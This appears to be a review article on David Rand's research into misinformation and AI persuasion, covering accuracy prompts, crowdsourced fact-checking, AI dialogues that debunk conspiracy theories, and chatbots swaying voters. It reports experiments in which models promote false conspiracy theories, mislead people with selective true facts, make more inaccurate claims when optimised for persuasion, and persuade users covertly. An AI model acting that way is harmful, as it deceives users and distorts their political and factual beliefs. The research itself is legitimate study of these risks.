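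Other participants in the same study received four short tips for spotting false news. People found the tips more helpful than the prompt, although the prompt was about twice as effective. The prompt's larger effect is some evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, because the tips made the researchers' aim more obvious.

Andrew Guess, a political scientist who was not one of the authors, told Schoenberger that the study showed "conclusively in my mind" that similar psychology underlies misinformation around the world. That is generous for a single survey that used only headlines about COVID-19. Le Foll, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on Arechar et al.'s (2023) "Understanding and Combatting Misinformation"*, reanalyzed the data and found that many of the statistical results held up, but that the published article was inconsistent with the original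 team's preregistered plan in places.

Accuracy prompts seem to have a small effect on what people say they will share. The evidence that they change real behavior still comes mainly from one Twitter experiment that followed people for a day.

### Crowdsourced fact-checking

Accuracy prompts don't identify which stories are false. Professional fact-checkers can do that, but Rand told MIT News that they "simply can't keep up", because misleading content is much easier to make than to check. Putting warning labels on only some false stories can also make people more likely to believe the false ones without a label, as Rand described in a lecture recorded as GBH's *Understanding and Reducing the Spread of Misinformation Online* (2020).

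Rand's alternative was to ask ordinary people to rate stories, then average their ratings. One person may rate a story too high and another too low, but these errors partly cancel out if people don't all make the same mistake. Averaging Democrats' and Republicans' ratings separately and giving the two averages equal weight can keep one party from dominating.

Pennycook and Rand first tried this with 60 news sites. In a 2019 PNAS paper, they reported that politically balanced ratings of people's trust in each site had a correlation of 0.90 with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

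Judging individual articles is harder. Jennifer Allen, then a doctoral student at MIT, studied this with Arechar, Pennycook and Rand in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021). They used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched the articles, while 1,128 laypeople read only the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from a small, balanced crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

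Arechar and colleagues found that crowds in other countries could also tell true headlines from false ones. In almost every country, the average of 15 ratings was higher for a randomly chosen true headline than for a randomly chosen false one more than 90 percent of the time. These headlines were clearly true or clearly false, so crowds would probably do worse with misleading stories that contain some truth. Organized groups could also abuse a crowd rating system by flagging accurate stories they dislike. The researchers suggested assigning stories to raters at random so that people can't choose which ones they rate.

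Rand also worked on misinformation with Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT and a co-author of the 16-country study. In one project, they found that video was not much more persuasive than text. In 2020 Rand said that fears about deepfakes, or convincingly faked videos, might be "a bit premature."

### What people see on social media

Allen and Rand worked with Duncan Watts, a computational social scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, to combine surveys with platform data. Surveys can measure how a headline affects its readers, and platform data can show how many people saw a story, but neither source can provide both measurements.

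*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, 2024) began with experiments measuring how headlines affected people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Rand and his coauthors then used crowd ratings and machine learning to estimate the same effect for 13,206 vaccine-related links that appeared on Facebook in early 2021, and multiplied each link's estimated effect by the number of times people saw it.

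Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated more per view than unflagged stories did, but they were seen much less. The flagged stories got about 8.7 million views in total, while a single *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated got nearly 55 million. That story was accurate, but readers could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed him. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total as flagged stories did.

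The estimate depends on headlines affecting people on Facebook as they do in a survey, and it concerns intentions, not actual vaccinations. But the difference in view counts is so large that the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. The finding also exposes a weakness in Rand's earlier approach, because accuracy prompts and fact-checks target false stories and would do little about a true story that misleads people.

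Two papers in PNAS in 2025 used only platform data. Thomas Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to posts. X shows a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The researchers found that 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats received notes marking them as misleading.

This result bears on the common objection that left-leaning fact-checkers decide what counts as misinformation in such comparisons. Pennycook told Cornell Chronicle that when a politically balanced group of laypeople rated the quality of news sources, people on the right still shared more misinformation. The data from X can't show why the difference exists, though, and users choose which posts to write notes on.

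In the other paper, Mosleh, Allen and Rand examined more than 10 million posts with links to news sites on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. On all seven platforms, posts that linked to lower-quality sites got more likes, shares and other responses on average. Higher-quality news still got far more responses in total, because people posted much more of it. The pattern appeared even where no algorithm ranked posts, so algorithms can't be the whole explanation. However, the study rated whole news sites, so a link it counted as lower-quality could lead to an accurate article.

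### Advice to companies and governments

Rand and Pennycook received a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, according to the University of Regina's *Fake news and social media*, which described their ultimate goal as getting social media companies to adopt methods they had tested. According to his biography at the Berkman Klein Center, Rand has regularly advised Google, Meta and TikTok on improving the information on their platforms, and has also advised the US and UK governments.

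Rand and Berinsky coordinated with Facebook on a crowdsourcing project, and Rand's team explored uses of accuracy prompts with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Two of Rand's coauthors on the 16-country study worked for Google, which could use the results. Such partnerships can let researchers see their ideas tried, but they also make independent checks like the one by Le Foll and colleagues more valuable.

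In the *Financial Times*, Rand also argued for crowdsourcing, urging social media companies to "democratize the moderation process itself." Meta moved in that direction in January 2025, when it announced it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with a system like Community Notes.

Pennycook said in 2024 that companies were becoming less willing to act against misinformation because critics called such efforts censorship. He argued that prompts and educational videos are not censorship, since people who see them still decide for themselves what is true.

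## Conversations with AI: the work on belief change and persuasion

In 2020, Rand called the panic over deepfakes premature and told MIT News that researchers needed "to do empirical tests about what matters" instead of relying on intuition. A few years later he was running such tests on conversations between people and AI models, and AI became his main subject.

This work began with Pennycook and Thomas Costello, a psychologist who had been in Rand's laboratory at MIT. Costello later worked at American University and is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He told Bittel that he had long wondered why people believe such different things, and that conspiracy beliefs interested him because they are so extreme. Most of the research he found was about preventing such beliefs, and little was about talking believers out of them.

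Debating people who believe a conspiracy theory is hard because they often know more about it than the person arguing with them. They also believe it for different reasons, so a prepared rebuttal may miss the ones that matter to a particular believer. An AI model can draw on a wide range of facts to answer whatever reasons a person gives.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists hold that people adopt conspiracy theories to meet a need, such as feeling in control or feeling unique. If so, evidence should do little to change their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

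Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who leaned towards believing their theory and randomly assigned them to one of two three-round conversations with the model. For the debunking dialogue, the researchers gave the model the person's reasons and rating and instructed it to change their mind. The control group talked with it about an unrelated topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, participants rated the same statement again.

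| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief after the debunking dialogue | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in belief in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference between the groups on the 100-point scale | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |

The control group was necessary because people chosen for their high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones when asked again, though this tendency accounts for very little of the fall. Costello told Bittel that the effect was four to five times larger than his team had expected, so they rechecked all their data.

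Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards, though less confidently. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who had the debunking dialogue dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The researchers found no significant rebound after 10 days or two months. The dialogue also worked on political theories, lowering belief in fraud in the 2020 US presidential election by 10.6 points. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by less, about 6 points.

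People may have lowered their ratings just to please the researchers. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, with Rand and Costello as senior authors, addressed this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, an experiment with 1,224 believers and a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some participants only read a message calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. That should have created the same pressure to please, but the dialogue lowered belief by 9 points more than the message did. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the dialogue lowered belief by 13 points, and about half of the effect remained a month later.

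In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) extended the method to theories about events still in the news. Bittel reports that it worked on theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. The team also runs DebunkBot, a website where anyone can try such a dialogue.

### The expression of concern

In 2026, after the 2024 paper had won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, *Science* published an expression of concern about it. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had learned of problems that made some of their published figures hard to reproduce. They investigated and reported two errors to the journal. The paper and the published analysis code used different rules for screening participants, and the public dataset contained extra rows added by a mistake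 in merging code.

Either error could change the results, since screening determines whose answers count and stray rows can distort an average. The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis that started from the raw data. They say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. *Science* was still evaluating them when it published the notice and appears not to have ruled since.

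Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that "none of the findings or conclusions will change", but he declined to give details during the evaluation, so outsiders can't yet check the reanalysis. Better support comes from Brendan Nyhan, a Dartmouth political scientist who was not involved in the study and who said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. New data can't contain the old dataset's errors, so the doubt is mainly about the exact figures from 2024, not about whether the dialogues work.

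### Why the dialogues work

The 2024 experiments could not show whether people changed their minds because of the evidence, the model's politeness or patience, or their own deference to a machine. A follow-up experiment with 1,297 people, *Just the facts*, varied the dialogue in eight ways to find out.

The dialogue still worked when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. It also worked when the AI kept its answers short, or gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed in only one version, where the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. Participants who said they were persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach.

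The experiment had about 160 people for each version, so it could have missed a small effect of persuasion without evidence. Even so, the contrast is hard to reconcile with the view that facts can't change believers' minds. It fits Pennycook and Rand's conclusion about false headlines in *Lazy, not biased*.

Deference to AI doesn't explain the effect either. Rand told Research Matters about another experiment in which some participants were told they were talking to an expert, so many assumed the expert was human, and the debunking worked just as well.

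### Persuading voters

Rand and two teams of coauthors published two papers on political persuasion on the same day in December 2025, one in *Nature* and the other in *Science*. He had told each team about the other's work. When the journals accepted the papers within a couple of weeks of each other, he asked the editors to publish them together.

Hause Lin led the *Nature* study, which tested whether AI could change how people planned to vote. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, the team asked about 2,000 people which candidate they preferred and which issue mattered most to them. Each person then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to promote either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew it was an AI, but the researchers did not tell them it had been assigned a candidate to promote.

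The conversations lasted about six minutes and moved preferences by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Rand said that among people who had not planned to vote for the promoted candidate, about 1 in 25 switched to that candidate. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, about 1 in 10 did.

Rand suspects that the effect was smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates, especially Trump. He added that three countries are too few to know. The chatbot had more influence on people who paid less attention to politics, which fits his explanation.

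If 1,000 Americans talked to the chatbot and half already supported its candidate, the US figure means that about 20 of the other 500 would switch. The researchers found that about a third of the effect remained five weeks later, so about 7 of those 20 would still support the chatbot's candidate. These are stated intentions, and some people may vote differently from what they tell a survey.

### What makes a model persuasive

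Kobi Hackenburg of the UK government's AI Security Institute and Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics led the *Science* paper, and Rand was one of its two senior authors. They wanted to know how someone could make a model more persuasive, so that regulators would know what to watch.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain each talk with one of 19 AI models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the effect.

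| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 points |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Having a second AI model pick the most persuasive of several replies (open-source models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
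| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 points |

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to someone's views, age or politics added only about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims. Techniques that political psychologists recommend, such as rephrasing an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

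The experiment in Poland also cast doubt on whether tailoring arguments to each person makes a chatbot more persuasive. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers told it to ignore what the person had said and make arguments that would appeal to anyone. This seems to conflict with the explanation proposed in the 2024 conspiracy paper, that debunking works because the AI answers each believer's own reasons. Tailoring may matter more for conspiracy theories because believers' reasons vary more, so a general argument could easily miss them. When Rabb and colleagues listed the claims people made for the Great Replacement, a theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, 60 percent of the claims came from only one participant each.

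The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, about 81 percent of their claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that a model built for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

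However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that models make more mistakes when they produce as many facts as possible.

Some of the effect lasted. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original change.

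### Persuading people of false theories

If facts are what persuade people, AI might be better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told an AI model to argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. Participants who heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

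| Average change in belief (100-point scale) | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief when promoting a theory about as much as it lowered belief when debunking one. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory. The instruction cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and left debunking nearly as effective. In 15 percent of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it did not do so, and belief fell.

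In the other 85 percent, GPT-4o still raised belief, often by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. As Rand said on Research Matters, "you can be very misleading using only accurate information." The vaccine-related stories on Facebook had the same problem.

The last experiment compared four leading models of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions.

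Two other results were more encouraging. The corrections reduced belief in the theories to below its starting level. When participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments against a theory made them much less willing to post in its favor, while arguments for it did not clearly make them more willing. This fits Pennycook and Rand's earlier finding that most people do not want to share false information, though nobody published the mock posts.

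### Rand on persuasion and disclosure

Discussing the election results on Research Matters, Rand said that one in ten people changing their minds "seems huge", and he estimated that the US effect was three or four times that of a normal political ad. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that AI models outperformed campaign ads, in two experiments with 19,145 people.

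Rand was surprised that several news articles had presented the findings as evidence that AI is not very persuasive. Others drew the opposite conclusion, such as Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Rand said people's readings of the findings depend on what they expected beforehand. Political scientists had found it almost impossible to change views of presidential candidates, while someone worried about mind control may notice that nine out of ten people did not switch. He doesn't think AI is anywhere near mind control.

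Rand's main policy proposal is disclosure. He thinks people who talk to an AI should know "who is responsible for it and who told it what to do," and that this matters more than knowing it is an AI. Ideally they would also see its instructions. He compared this to the "paid for by" notice on a political ad. In an experiment his group had just run, reminding people that an AI may have instructions to take a side made it about half as persuasive on a policy issue.

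*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports the distinction. It used 60 of the British policy positions from Hackenburg and Tappin's study and found that simply labeling the chatbot as AI did little, while disclosing that it intended to persuade reduced its persuasive effect on all 60.

But *Just the facts* found that debunking still worked when people knew the AI wanted to change their minds. Perhaps suspicion matters less when the AI is answering a specific factual claim than when it is arguing for a policy. If so, disclosure would weaken political persuasion without much harm to debunking, which would be good for Rand's proposal. No single experiment has compared the two cases.

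### Persuasion outside the survey

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in a conversation. When Reiley suggested that a chatbot could have changed the US election if everyone had talked to it and it had favored one side, Rand replied, "Both of those are big ifs." Hackenburg and colleagues likewise doubted that people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI.

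In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

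The 21-point change supports Rand's finding that a focused conversation can change minds. The 1-point change suggests that such experiments are weak evidence of what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Covert persuasion may have failed because the policy rarely came up rather than because people resisted the arguments, but a real campaign would have the same problem. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate. Their study covered one policy and did not test a chatbot promoting a candidate, so it doesn't rule out larger effects in other cases.

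Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly transform campaigning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models, yet there is no evidence of large effects in the real world. Because covert campaigns are hard to detect, this lack of evidence is weaker than an experimental result.

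The effects may also fade more than the early follow-ups suggested. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a later study by Hackenburg and Tappin that did not include Rand, AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately but by only 1.9 points at a follow-up months later.

Rabb and colleagues acknowledged that debunking faces the same problem of attention, because believers have to be willing to talk to the chatbot. On X, though, many people already ask AI to check facts. Rand, Renault and Mosleh counted 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok, X's own AI bot, and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (2026) summarizes their finding that people who asked Grok were more often Republicans, while people who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats.

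The researchers also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. Grok did almost as well as a professional by this measure, but that is a loose standard when professionals disagree so often. The data also can't show whether Grok's answers changed anyone's mind, and some users seem to tag the bot only to mock the person who posted. Another study, of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, found that its answers often reached few people. Most of the posts users asked about had not received a note from Community Notes, X's main correction system.
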